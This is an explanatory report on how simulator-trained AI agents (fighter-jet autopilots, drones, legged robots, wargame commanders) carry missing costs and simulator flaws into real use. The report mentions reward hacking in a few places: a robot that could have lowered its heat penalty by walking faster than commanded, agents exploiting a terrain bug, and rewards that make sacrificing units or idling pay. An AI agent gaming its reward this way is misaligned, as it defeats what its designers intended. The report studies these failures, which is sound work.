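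In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose passes.

Press accounts differ on whether 21 was the total number of flights or only the number before the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights began. The Air Force's own release, Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), gives 21 test flights in total. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* spreads the 21 over three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023, the month of the dogfights, so 21 is more likely the total.

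Two other published figures cover different sets of flights. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights in December 2022, but ACE shared those with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme on longer-range combat, so subtracting 12 from 21 does not give the number of later flights. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, mentions about two dozen flights, all after the first dogfight.

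Reports of the speeds are more confused. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen of the Test Pilot School said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour. The Washington Times took this as the speed of the X-62A alone, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the aircraft flew at Mach 2. Karlen almost certainly meant the closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600. That fits the speed of just over 550 miles per hour that Copp reported for a similar flight in May 2024. Even if one aircraft had flown at 1,200 miles per hour, that would be only Mach 1.6 to 1.8, depending on altitude.

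At that closing speed, the two aircraft would close a 2,000-foot gap in a little over one second. Colonel James Valpiani, who then commanded the school, said dogfight practice had caused dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades.

Engineers at Shield AI, one of the developers, set a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet for the live tests. Breaching either limit meant calling off the fight. These limits and the earlier figures show how much the live conditions differed from those of the 2020 contest.

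| | AlphaDogfight simulator | Navy pilot training | X-62A tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude floor | 1,000 ft | Usually 5,000 ft | 10,000 ft |
| Close passes | No penalty from ahead; most damage at 500 ft | Forward-quarter gun shots forbidden | At least 1,000 ft apart |
| Load on the airframe | Displayed, not scored | Felt by the pilot | Rules added before flight, plus safety trips |
| Opponent's position | Exact | From eyes and sensors | Exact, supplied by the opponent |

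The last row affects how well the tests can validate the simulator. Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes that the agents in ACE got their data directly from the other aircraft and not from sensors. The flights kept this simplification from the simulator, though they removed many others.

According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI during the dogfights. A speaker in DARPA's video said the agents broke no training rules during the campaign. Neither statement shows how often the aircraft's own limits were triggered, because they can trip automatically without the pilot using the switch. Copp reported that the two jets passed within 1,000 feet of each other on the May 2024 flight with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board. Taken literally, that is closer than Shield AI's limit, but the figure may just be a reporter's round number.

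The Air Force has kept the win-loss record secret for reasons of national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued, reasonably, that asking who won misses much of the tests' purpose. But the record would help show how much fighting ability an agent loses when it has to respect the aircraft's structural limits and keep its distance. Copp reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gave no numbers and didn't say which rules applied.

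### Closing too fast for a gun shot

One unwanted behaviour seems to have carried over from the simulator to the aircraft. The evidence comes from *Autonomy for the World*, a case study Shield AI published about its own product. Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, but the agent that flew was not necessarily the one that won the 2020 contest.

Shield AI says that in early test flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target. The company's engineers built the rule into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests.

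The programme came closest to measuring carry-over when it flew two versions of the agent in the same real aircraft, one trained without a constraint on closing speed and one trained with it. Pilots noticed the difference. The explanation for where the behaviour came from is also plausible because the 2020 damage formula rewarded short range, although Shield AI has not said what reward its later agents trained on.

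However, Shield AI doesn't report closing speeds, distances or the number of flights. It was also updating its agents between flights, so other changes may have contributed. The company presents the episode as an example of a mismatch between the simulator and the real world, which suggests a different explanation. Perhaps the agent closed at a sensible rate in simulation but too fast in the air because the real aircraft responded differently. That would be a dynamics gap and wouldn't require a missing cost. The logs would settle this, because if the agent closed just as fast in the simulator, the fault was in the simulator's scoring, which didn't penalize closing too fast.

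Shield AI reports that the agent became more accurate under the constraint, which slightly favours the wrong-physics explanation. If closing fast had produced more hits at greater risk, the constraint should have reduced accuracy. Either the aggression was not helping in real flight, or the earlier agent had not finished learning.

By the time of these flights, Shield AI required an agent to win more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive before it could fly. The company also tested how smoothly the agent controlled the aircraft and how efficiently it used g, both of which the 2020 contest had ignored. It does not say whether these two measures counted in the training reward or only in the tests afterwards.

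### Have Remy and the push into negative g

After the 2020 contest, Lockheed's engineers wrote that they wanted to try domain randomization and imperfect information as steps toward flying real aircraft. In 2025 they worked with Test Pilot School students on a project called Have Remy, in which agents on the X-62A tried to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America interviewed two of the Air Force participants, flight test engineer James Wang and fighter pilot Young Wu.

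Lockheed trained dozens of agents in simple, randomized simulations, and the best went on to more detailed simulations. In the last of these, the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five agents then flew the aircraft, over about half a dozen flights in the autumn. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent fly until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits.

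The agents mostly did what the crew expected, rolling and pulling or weaving from side to side. Wang remembered one exception, when the agent needed to turn left. A pilot would have banked left and pulled, but the agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats in negative g and led into a dive. He called the flight "extremely nauseating".

People tolerate negative g badly, and fighter airframes withstand much less of it than positive g. A policy trained without a penalty for straining the pilot or the airframe might well make a negative-g turn if it needed less rolling. But nobody has published the agent's reward. That reward may have penalized negative g, and the turn's benefits may have outweighed the penalty. Wang did not say how many g the turn reached, or whether the same agent had flown it in simulation.

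The Air Force wants such agents mainly for uncrewed jets, where there is no crew to get sick and an unfamiliar turn might even be an advantage against a missile. The load on the airframe would still matter, as would the effect on any onboard equipment that needs positive g to work properly.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports a total of more than 100 test points and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". The participants judged transfer by whether the agents managed the step from simulation to flight, not by whether they escaped every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. That is a reasonable test of the dynamics, but an agent that transfers perfectly also keeps any behavior its reward failed to discourage, and the left turn may be an example.

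Lockheed tested software that monitors how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation, and its engineers could recreate in the simulator the behaviour they saw in the air. They could use these tools to find out what caused the turn, but the company has not described what they found.

### Flights in 2026

In April 2026, X-62A flight tests removed one of the simulator's remaining simplifications. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent used data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of a real T-38 training jet over eight flights. These were intercepts, not dogfights, so they provide little evidence about hard turning or close gun attacks.

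AI agents have also flown aircraft other than the X-62A. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that one was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. The jet was fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control and leaves the core software unchanged. DARPA plans to use these aircraft for combat at longer range with several agents at once.

In a second X-62A project that April, the Test Pilot School tested stronger safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from crossing operational limits set by its users, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The published account does not report how often an agent would have crossed those limits without the rules.

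## What happens to heat, power and wear when robots leave the simulator?

An overheated robot dog shuts down and cools off, so engineers can run an experiment on it that nobody would try with an F-16. They can compare, on real hardware, a policy trained without a penalty for effects such as heating and a policy trained with one. In one such test in March 2026, a quadruped stopped after 7 minutes under the policy trained without the penalty and walked for more than 26 minutes under the other. Other hardware comparisons point the same way, but most of their baseline policies had already been penalized for some related quantity in training, so those comparisons measure something narrower than carry-over.

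### Quadrotors that shook in flight

The lowest-level controller of a quadrotor drone sets the power of four motors many times a second, so that the drone turns at the rate its pilot commands. Koch and colleagues at Boston University trained such controllers in simulation with a system called Neuroflight. Its reward already discouraged rough and heavy use of the motors. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, give the formulas. If yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the command to motor i at step t, between 0 and 1, the penalty for sudden changes was

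−100 · maxᵢ | yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − yₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ |

The policy also received a bonus reward of up to 1,000 per step for low average motor use if the drone was turning at close to the right rate.

On the real drone, the motor commands oscillated, most strongly at about 330 cycles a second. The oscillation heated the motors and drained the battery, and only one of dozens of trained policies was controllable. Mysore and colleagues describe the same control as consistently smooth in simulation, which would make the difference a dynamics gap.

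*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) scored roughness by how much high-frequency motion the motor commands contained. The best Neuroflight policy scored 3.23 in simulation and 4.3 in flight, while a conventional PID controller, which has no neural network, scored 0.29 and 0.4. Both got rougher by about a third in the real world, so most of Neuroflight's roughness was already present in the simulator, where there were no physical motors to heat.

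The group's remedy was Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS. It subtracts two terms from the objective J that training maximises:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

The first term penalises a policy π for issuing different commands at successive moments. The second penalises differences between the command in state sₜ and the command in a slightly altered copy, s̄ₜ, so that a little sensor noise doesn't jerk the motors. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the first and second terms, respectively. The simulator doesn't have to compute power or heat for either term, because both depend only on the policy's outputs.

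| Controller in real flight | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (amps) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| First CAPS term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Second CAPS term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both CAPS terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The drop from 22.87 to 4.86 amps is the "almost 80%" reduction in power the group reports. Some of the drop may come from looser tracking, since the error nearly doubled. But the PID controller drew 8 amps and tracked as accurately as Neuroflight, so about 15 of Neuroflight's 23 amps did not improve its accuracy.

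These flights don't isolate the effect of costs missing from the simulator, because Neuroflight's reward already penalised sudden changes. That would require flying a policy trained on tracking error alone, which the group thought would probably be unsafe. In simulation, adding CAPS to such training greatly reduced motor use at similar accuracy.

The oscillation may not have been exploitation in the usual sense either. Mysore and colleagues built a toy problem in which the policy receives its distance from a goal and moves by whatever number it outputs. The best policy outputs exactly that distance, but standard algorithms learned to swing between extremes, which overshot the goal and tracked it less accurately. The oscillation didn't raise the score in this problem. Training seems to have settled on it early, and without a penalty for jerky actions, the reward did too little to correct it.

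### How a motor overheats

An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through its windings, and the windings' resistance turns some of that current into heat. The heat grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples it. It escapes faster the hotter the motor is relative to the air:

C · dT/dt = I²R − (T − T_air) / R_th

Here T is the motor's temperature, C its heat capacity, I the current, R the electrical resistance and R_th the resistance to heat flowing out. The temperature stops rising when the two terms on the right are equal. The motors in a robot's leg sit close together and warm each other, so a model of the whole robot adds a heat-exchange term for each pair of neighbouring motors.

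Common robot simulators compute forces and motion but leave out heat, power and wear. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) explain that heat needs its own model of electrical losses, conduction and cooling, and that it builds up over tens of minutes, far longer than a training episode. By Ségas and colleagues' figures, an extra 10 watts of heat warms one of their robot's motors by about half a degree in 20 seconds but would eventually warm it by about twenty degrees, so most of the warming falls outside the episode.

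Engineers fit a thermal model by recording a real robot's motor temperatures and adjusting the model's parameters until it reproduces them. Ségas and colleagues used two runs of more than four hours each on one Unitree Go2, varying its speed, load and stance. Temperatures alone can't determine the parameters, because multiplying every heat source, heat capacity and conductance by the same factor leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged. The team therefore measured electrical power to set the scale. Without the power measurements, the fitted value for the robot's standby power was 18 watts, while the measured value was 44. The final model has 22 parameters, and its typical error averaged under 1 °C on 21 further runs, some of them on a second robot.

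### Walking with a charge for heat

The March 2026 test appears in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*. The researchers added a thermal model of the Unitree A1 to their simulator and let the policy observe all twelve motor temperatures. A simulated episode lasted only 20 seconds, so they started many of the motors near or above the 60 °C limit and loaded the robots with up to 4 kg. The reward then penalised any motor that broke the condition

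dT/dt ≤ γ (T_max − T)

where T_max is the limit and γ is a positive constant. A cool motor may warm quickly under this rule, while a motor at the limit may not warm at all.

In the hardware test, the researchers strapped a 3 kg load to an A1 and commanded it to walk at 1 m/s on flat ground. The baseline policy was trained without the temperature term, and nothing else in its reward directly penalised torque or energy. Under this policy, the robot's front-left knee motor overheated, and the robot stopped after about 7 minutes. Under the policy trained with the term, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. Every motor stayed below 60 °C, and the robot tracked the commanded speed about as well as it did under the baseline.

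This comparison comes closer to the definition of carry-over than any other hardware comparison here, because the robot, load and commanded speed were the same and the reward differed by one term. However, the paper doesn't report the number of trials, and the team couldn't match the starting temperatures outdoors. A cooler start would delay overheating, so the 7 and the 26 are rough figures. Starting temperature is less likely to explain why one policy overheated and the other ran until its battery died without overheating.

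To find the mechanism, the researchers simulated the robot with a heavier, off-centre load. The thermal-aware policy held the body higher and took more frequent steps. This posture gave the joints better leverage, so they supported the same weight with less torque. But the robot kept the posture even when its motors were cool, which made it worse suited to stairs and steep slopes.

In May 2026, Wan, Lin and colleagues addressed that drawback in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*. They trained an ordinary policy on slopes and stairs without penalising heat, froze it, and then trained a second network to add corrections to its joint commands. Training penalised this second network for heating the motors, steeply above about 50 °C, and for making large corrections, so corrections had little benefit while the motors were cool. Their thermal model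 had a mean squared error below 2.5 °C², which corresponds to a typical error of up to about 1.6 °C.

A real A1 then carried a 3 kg load along a 650-metre outdoor route. Under the ordinary policy, a knee motor passed its limit after about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. With the corrections, the robot finished in about 13 minutes and its motors stayed below 50 °C. The paper describes one route and doesn't mention repeat runs. The run ended when the robot completed the route, so the 13 minutes don't show how long it could have lasted.

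In simulated trials where the motors started at 58 °C, they overheated about 70% of the time under the ordinary policy and less than 10% under the corrected one. But the corrected robot strayed from its path in about 70% of trials on stairs and 45% on slopes. Wan and colleagues explain that the robot changed heading to slow the rise in temperature. Its motors were protected partly because it left the route, which would be a failure for a user who needed something carried upstairs.

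In November, Ségas and colleagues removed temperature from the policy's inputs. Their reward penalises the temperatures the motors would settle at if the robot kept walking the same way. The thermal model computes these from about a second of torques and joint speeds, so a change of gait changes the penalty almost at once. The penalty falls mainly on the hottest motors, because one hot motor is enough to shut the robot down.

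Moving air cools the motors, so the model predicts lower temperatures at higher speeds. A policy might therefore have reduced the new penalty by walking faster than commanded. To prevent this reward hacking, the team used the commanded speed in the calculation instead of the measured speed.

With a 5 kg load, the thermal policy walked 10 km in 174 minutes before its battery ran out, while the baseline overheated after 19 minutes. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, carrying no load, the thermal policy completed 47 laps and the baseline 25. Each result comes from a single endurance run, but the baseline had the cooler room both times, so room temperature did not favour the thermal policy.

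The joint-power penalty in the baseline's reward was a poor substitute for a penalty on heat, but a penalty on squared torque, which any of these simulators can compute, may be a better one. In simulation, with the 5 kg load, the model predicted that the baseline's hottest motor would settle at 131 °C. A heavy squared-torque penalty brought that down to 80 °C, and the full thermal reward brought it down to 72 °C. The team ran endurance tests only on the baseline and the thermal policy, so nobody knows how long a policy trained with the squared-torque penalty would last on a real robot.

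The trade-off for the thermal policy was a slightly larger speed error on simulated stairs, up 18–19%, or 0.02–0.03 m/s. The simulator slightly underestimated the hottest motor's settling temperature. Calculations from the real robot's torques gave a temperature 4.6 °C higher than the simulated figure with the load and 0.8 °C higher without it.

How heat is distributed across a robot's motors can matter more than the total. Matsuzawa and colleagues tested a Go2-W, a version of the Go2 with wheels for feet. Under the manufacturer's controller, its legs slowly spread as it rolled, which loaded the hip motors, and one run at 1 m/s ended in a shutdown at 34 minutes. The team trained a policy that regularly lifts the robot's feet, and in the same conditions the hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C. Total squared torque rose by 15%, but at the hips it fell by about 60%, so a penalty on the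 total would have favoured the controller that overheated. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a training penalty, because the manufacturer doesn't disclose how its controller works.

### A price or a budget

All of these rewards put a price on the cost, and the designer has to choose how high. A constraint sets a budget instead. Training looks for the policy with the highest return J among those whose cost C stays within a limit b. *ECO*, the humanoid walking study, uses a standard way of doing this, which is to maximise

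J(π) − λ (C(π) − b)

and adjust λ during training. While the policy is over budget, λ rises and energy becomes more expensive. Once the policy is under budget, λ falls, if necessary to zero. The constraint works like a penalty whose weight the algorithm keeps resetting.

The study limited one policy to 60 joules over 24 seconds of slow walking, or 2.5 watts. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary policies with nine energy penalty weights. Low weights barely reduced energy use, and high ones made the robot fall. On the real 70 cm tall robot, the constrained policy averaged 1.75 watts and a penalised one averaged 3.91. Each policy made ten 10-second runs at about 0.12 m/s.

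In the training simulator, the same two policies had used 2.20 and 3.13 watts. The gap between them more than doubled on hardware, from 0.9 to 2.2 watts, so the simulation ranked them correctly but badly underestimated the difference. The hardware readings varied a lot from run to run. The baseline was also penalized for energy use during training, so the 2.2-watt gap reflects the advantage of an energy limit over an energy penalty. It doesn't show what happens on hardware when training ignores energy use.

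An energy budget still needs tuning. The researchers tried five limits, from 20 to 100 joules, and chose 60 as the best compromise between energy use and stable walking. But an engineer can reason about joules more easily than about a reward weight of −0.015. With five constraints at once, the robot fell much sooner in simulation, and no method met the limit on collisions between its own limbs.

The choice between a budget and a penalty also depends on the kind of cost. A budget suits a cost with a threshold, such as a temperature that triggers a shutdown, because heat below the threshold may do little harm. But every joule of battery charge is worth saving, and a budget of 60 joules doesn't reward a policy for using only 40. The March thermal reward combined the two approaches by applying a penalty only when a motor exceeded its limit.

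The energy budget covered only mechanical power, so it still left out resistive heat, although the robot's liquid-cooled leg motors may have made heat less of a problem.

### An arm that used less energy than predicted

Real robots can use less energy than the simulator predicts. In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026) trained a policy to move the left arm of a Unitree G1 to a target, with apple picking in mind. Successful reaches used an average of 98 joules in simulation, while 30 reaches on the real robot averaged 71.5 joules.

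Most of the difference comes from the simulator's physics, which assumed that each joint reached its commanded speed within a single step of 0.01 seconds. Going from rest to the maximum of 2.5 radians per second that fast takes an acceleration of 250 radians per second squared, and the simulator calculated torques of up to 199 newton-metres for such moves. The real arm had a soft low-level controller and a safety limit on torque, and never exceeded 21 newton-metres. Because resistive heat grows with the square of torque, the simulated arm lost far more energy as heat.

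The targets were also easier on the robot. In simulation they came from the arm's whole range of motion, but on the robot the team used only reachable targets at least 10 cm in front of the torso. The team also calculated the real arm's energy use from logged torques and speeds, using a power model fitted to the arm, rather than metering it directly.

The low-level controller matters as much as the policy here. In a more detailed simulator, stiffening the controller raised the same frozen policy's average energy use from 231 to 1,025 joules. Anyone comparing how much two policies carry the simulator's missing costs into reality would need to keep the controller settings fixed.

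A robot can use less energy in reality than in simulation and still carry over wasteful behavior it learned there, but Deniz and colleagues didn't train the second policy needed to measure this. Their simulator computed electrical energy at every step, but the reward gave it zero weight and included only a small penalty on squared torque, so most of the energy use went unscored. The policy seems to have wasted energy, since a simple planned trajectory reached the same simulated targets with only 22 joules, although the planner knew the final joint angles and the policy had to work them out.

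### Wear

Wear has been studied less than heat or power. Mysore and colleagues conclude that CAPS reduced wear on the drone's motors, which is plausible, but in flight they measured tracking, current and smoothness, not wear directly. Heat shows up within minutes and an empty battery within hours, whereas gear wear might take months of use to appear.

Penalizing heat during training could increase wear elsewhere. The thermal-aware A1 took more frequent steps, and the Go2-W stayed cool by lifting and planting its wheels about twice a second. Both gaits might put more impacts through the feet and joints. But the energy-constrained humanoid walked with lower knee torque and appeared to step more lightly, so wear could also decrease.

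### Can too much realism stop a policy from learning?

These penalties help, but adding every one an engineer can think of could make learning harder. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that realism can get in the way of learning, though they focus on realistic physics, such as torque limits, friction and delays, more than on penalties in the reward.

Their main example is size. Reinforcement learning explores by adding random variation to a policy's commands. If engineers scale up a robot by a factor c in every direction, its mass grows as c³ and its limbs' lever arms as c, so the joint stiffness needed to hold it up grows as c⁴. The torque available from its motors grows only as c³. The same random variation in a joint command therefore uses a share of the available torque proportional to c. A large humanoid keeps hitting its torque limits and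 learns slowly.

One proposed method first trains a policy to walk in an idealised simulator with no joint friction, delays or torque limits. During this training, a second model learns to predict the robot's next joint positions. A new policy then trains in a realistic simulator, with a reward for matching those predictions. The researchers used this method on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, but report no measured comparison with the usual approach.

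The results on heat and energy partly support the worry. When Wan and colleagues added the heat penalty to a single policy on difficult terrain, the robot ended up standing still, which keeps the motors cool. Ségas and colleagues found that above a certain weight on the squared-torque penalty, policies no longer learned to walk on every terrain. The humanoid's trouble with five constraints is consistent with these results.

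But other results suggest that the timing and form of a penalty matter more than whether there is one. Ségas and colleagues turned on their thermal reward only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the policy could already handle the terrain. The final policy, a single network, climbed real stairs and stayed cool, which counts against Wan and colleagues' view that one network can't manage both. CAPS needed a tenth of Neuroflight's training data, although the CAPS team also simplified the reward. On standard simulated tasks, CAPS raised the score of a four-legged walker under all four algorithms tested but lowered the score on a pendulum task under three of them.

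Morgenstein's proposal also works in stages, so penalties can still be added late. One risk is that a policy rewarded for copying another's joint positions will tend to copy its posture too, and posture was the main difference between the quadrupeds that ran cool and those that overheated. If the first stage ignores heat and produces a deep crouch, a heat penalty added in the second stage has to outweigh the reward for imitating that crouch.

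## What do trained agents do in combat simulators where losses are free?

Agents that command simulated forces learn much as the robots did, by fighting many battles and repeating whatever raised the score. If the score ignores the agent's own losses, training gives it no reason to spare its units unless it needs them to win. Two of the six recent scoring schemes compared below ignore these losses. The other four count them, but none of the six penalizes ammunition use, civilian harm or escalation. None of these studies followed an agent into a real operation, so all the evidence comes from simulators.

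### Eurisko's expendable fleets

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, designed the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. In the game, part of the Traveller series, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on warships. Eurisko learned from simulated battles in a way similar to a trained policy, but it was not a policy itself because Lenat played the matches. It altered a fleet, tested it in battle against an earlier one, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules.

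The main source is Lenat's own paper, *EURISKO* (1983). Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 5. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one, which it sank in the fifth.

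The organisers restored the winner's fleet to full strength before its next match, so losing those 50 ships did not weaken Eurisko later. A real navy would have started its second battle with 46 ships and would also have lost people. Lenat mentions ships with crews of about 100, and at that size the 50 ships would have had about 5,000 people aboard. These consequences fall outside the episode, because a victory with one surviving ship counted as much as a victory with 96.

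The losses look less wasteful when measured in credits. If both sides spent their whole budget and the ships within each fleet cost about the same, the first exchange cost Eurisko around 160 billion credits and its opponent 250 billion. Trading many cheap ships for a few expensive ones could make sense in a real war, at least if the cheap ships had no crew.

Eurisko's other discoveries depended on unrealistic rules about how ships behaved, so they are examples of wrong physics. A hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit removed one person without reducing the ship's ability to fight. The 1981 fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others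 withdrew, made repairs and returned. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

The organisers banned repairs for 1982, and Eurisko won again with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour. Lenat wrote that little of what it found would apply to real naval design.

The best-known retelling, Gladwell's *How David Beats Goliath* (2009), says that Eurisko sank its own ships as soon as they took damage and that Lenat called its solutions "socially horrifying". Sinking damaged ships would be the clearest example of free losses in the story, but Lenat's 1983 paper does not mention it. Gladwell also describes a thousand defenceless, immobile ships, which matches neither the 96 armoured ships of 1981 nor the fast ones of 1982.

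Nearly everything known about the tournaments comes from Lenat. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, adds that the program fought some 10,000 simulated battles and that the organisers asked Lenat not to return, but this account also draws on Lenat. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's output every morning, deleted rules he thought were bad, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Some of this may become possible to check, since White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports finding the program's code in public archives in 2023. It is uncertain whether the Traveller material survives with it.

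### Tanks on impassable ground

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained at the US Army Research Laboratory to command a brigade-sized attack. A Blue force had to cross a wadi, or desert watercourse, and defeat a Red force. The researchers built the scenario in both a modified version of the video game StarCraft II and OpSim, a military planning simulator.

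In early experiments, an agent discovered that a flaw in the simulator let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. This was a dynamics gap, because the simulator got the result of a movement order wrong. Even a reward that penalised every real loss would not have discouraged the agent, since the simulated vehicles crossed safely. Correcting the terrain would end the behaviour without changing the reward. On real ground the shortcut would fail because the vehicles would stop or get stuck, and some might be lost in the attempt.

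The OpSim version also had missing costs, but they were different ones. Its reward was

- −1 for each friendly unit destroyed and −0.5 for each one damaged
- +1 for each enemy unit destroyed and +0.5 for each one damaged
- −0.01 at every step for each kilometre from the goal

The agent observed how much fuel and ammunition it had used, but its reward didn't depend on either. OpSim already had criteria for both, along with casualties and lost equipment, which it uses to rank plans for human planners.

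The reward penalised the agent for losing its own units, and the trained agent lost few. Over 100 simulated battles it lost an average of 0.4 units, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts. It also destroyed more enemy units, 8.4 against 5.4. It fought with its fighting infantry and armour companies and kept vulnerable units out of contact. These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the rule-based commander differed from the agent in many other ways.

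Goecks and colleagues still worried that their agents would sacrifice units whenever the total reward was higher. Whether that happens depends on how the reward weights each outcome. In the OpSim reward, an agent that loses one unit to destroy two gains a point overall. An agent that waits for ten steps at 10 km from the goal loses a point, the same penalty as for losing a unit. A human commander might find either trade-off unacceptable, and the researchers say the reward terms are hard to balance.

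### Decoys, jammers and air defences

Some military equipment is meant to be lost. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained agents for the research organisation RAND on highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles. The agents learned to combine strike aircraft with jammers, which interfere with the enemy's radar, or with decoys, which mislead it. A cheap decoy may be worth losing, but losing a jamming aircraft may kill its crew. If the simulator treats both as units that help the strike aircraft get through, an agent can learn to value them differently only from the reward.

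Zhang and colleagues warn that the choice of reward can change an agent's behaviour drastically, often in unexpected ways, and they recommend designing rewards to capture acceptable risk as well as the mission's purpose. Real missions offer little guidance for this, because very few have faced air defences, compared with the amount of data machine learning normally uses. Nearly all of those missions succeeded, so there are few failures against which to check a simulator's predictions.

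### An enemy that does not count its dead

Red Force Response is a planning tool in which the agent controls the enemy, Red, to show a commander what an enemy might do. The consultancy Frazer-Nash built it for a project of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Chance, Pender and colleagues described it in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, which appeared in a NATO publication.

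In its main test, Red aircraft had to destroy Blue's armoured vehicles before the vehicles captured two bridges. The reward counted only Blue's losses. A Red unit earned one point for each Blue unit it destroyed, and every Red unit still alive at the end earned another point if all the Blue armour was gone. Each unit also lost a small amount of reward over time, a "living cost" meant to encourage decisive action.

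After 17,587 training episodes, Red won 91% of 200 test campaigns. A plan written by a person won 27%.

The reward did not penalize the loss of a Red unit, but survival had some value because a destroyed unit could not earn the victory point or destroy anything else. Leaving aside the living cost, an aircraft scored two points whether it destroyed two Blue units and was then shot down, or destroyed one and survived until victory. If the living cost stopped at destruction, a unit with no targets left and no prospect of victory would have scored slightly higher by being destroyed than by surviving.

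The trained agent took some precautions. It protected the strike aircraft it needed to win, and it held its other attackers at the edge of missile range until they could all strike the air defences together. But Chance and colleagues note that a real Red commander might not accept the risks it took. They report win rates and total reward but not how many Red units survived, so the losses that came with the 91% win rate are unknown.

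A commander preparing for the worst may want to see what a reckless enemy could do, but treating the agent's plan as a forecast is dangerous. If the real enemy wants to keep its aircraft for the next battle, Blue could prepare for a reckless attack that never comes and be unprepared for a more cautious one.

The same team trained another agent to defend a coastline in Command: Modern Operations, a more detailed simulator. The agent won 85% of the time after training with an additional bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Its reward also ignored Red losses and encouraged the use of ammunition. Each attack on an enemy unit earned five points, while winning one step sooner earned one, so an agent could gain by firing more before it finished the battle.

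### Charging for casualties can stop the fighting

AGAMOTTO, a US Army research prototype, is meant to help small-unit leaders plan attacks within hours. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) describes tests in which a squad of about ten simulated soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a model of a training village in California. The agent lost 0.50 points for each of its soldiers killed and gained 0.45 for each enemy killed. It gained 5 points for wiping out the enemy squad and lost 5 if its own squad was wiped out. It also gained 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy.

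With the standard settings, training took nearly four hours. The squad then lost nobody and killed nobody, but still scored an average of 7.75 points, presumably for walking towards the enemy. Corbett thinks the agent had settled on a locally good plan and missed a better one. The reward may also have encouraged this, because an approach lasting the full 5,000 steps could earn up to 10 points if the agent made a decision at every step, while destroying the enemy ended the episode and stopped the squad earning more for approaching. Similarly, the walking robot penalised for using energy first learned to stand still.

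One variant comes close to testing whether penalizing losses matters. It removed both the reward for killing individual soldiers and the penalty for losing them, but kept the points for whole squads. The agent then averaged one kill and half a friendly death per episode. Friendly deaths are the expected effect of removing the penalty, but they are hard to attribute to it because the reward for kills was removed too, and because a training setting alone can change the results by as much. Another variant, which kept every penalty and only lowered the learning rate, averaged one friendly death and no kills.

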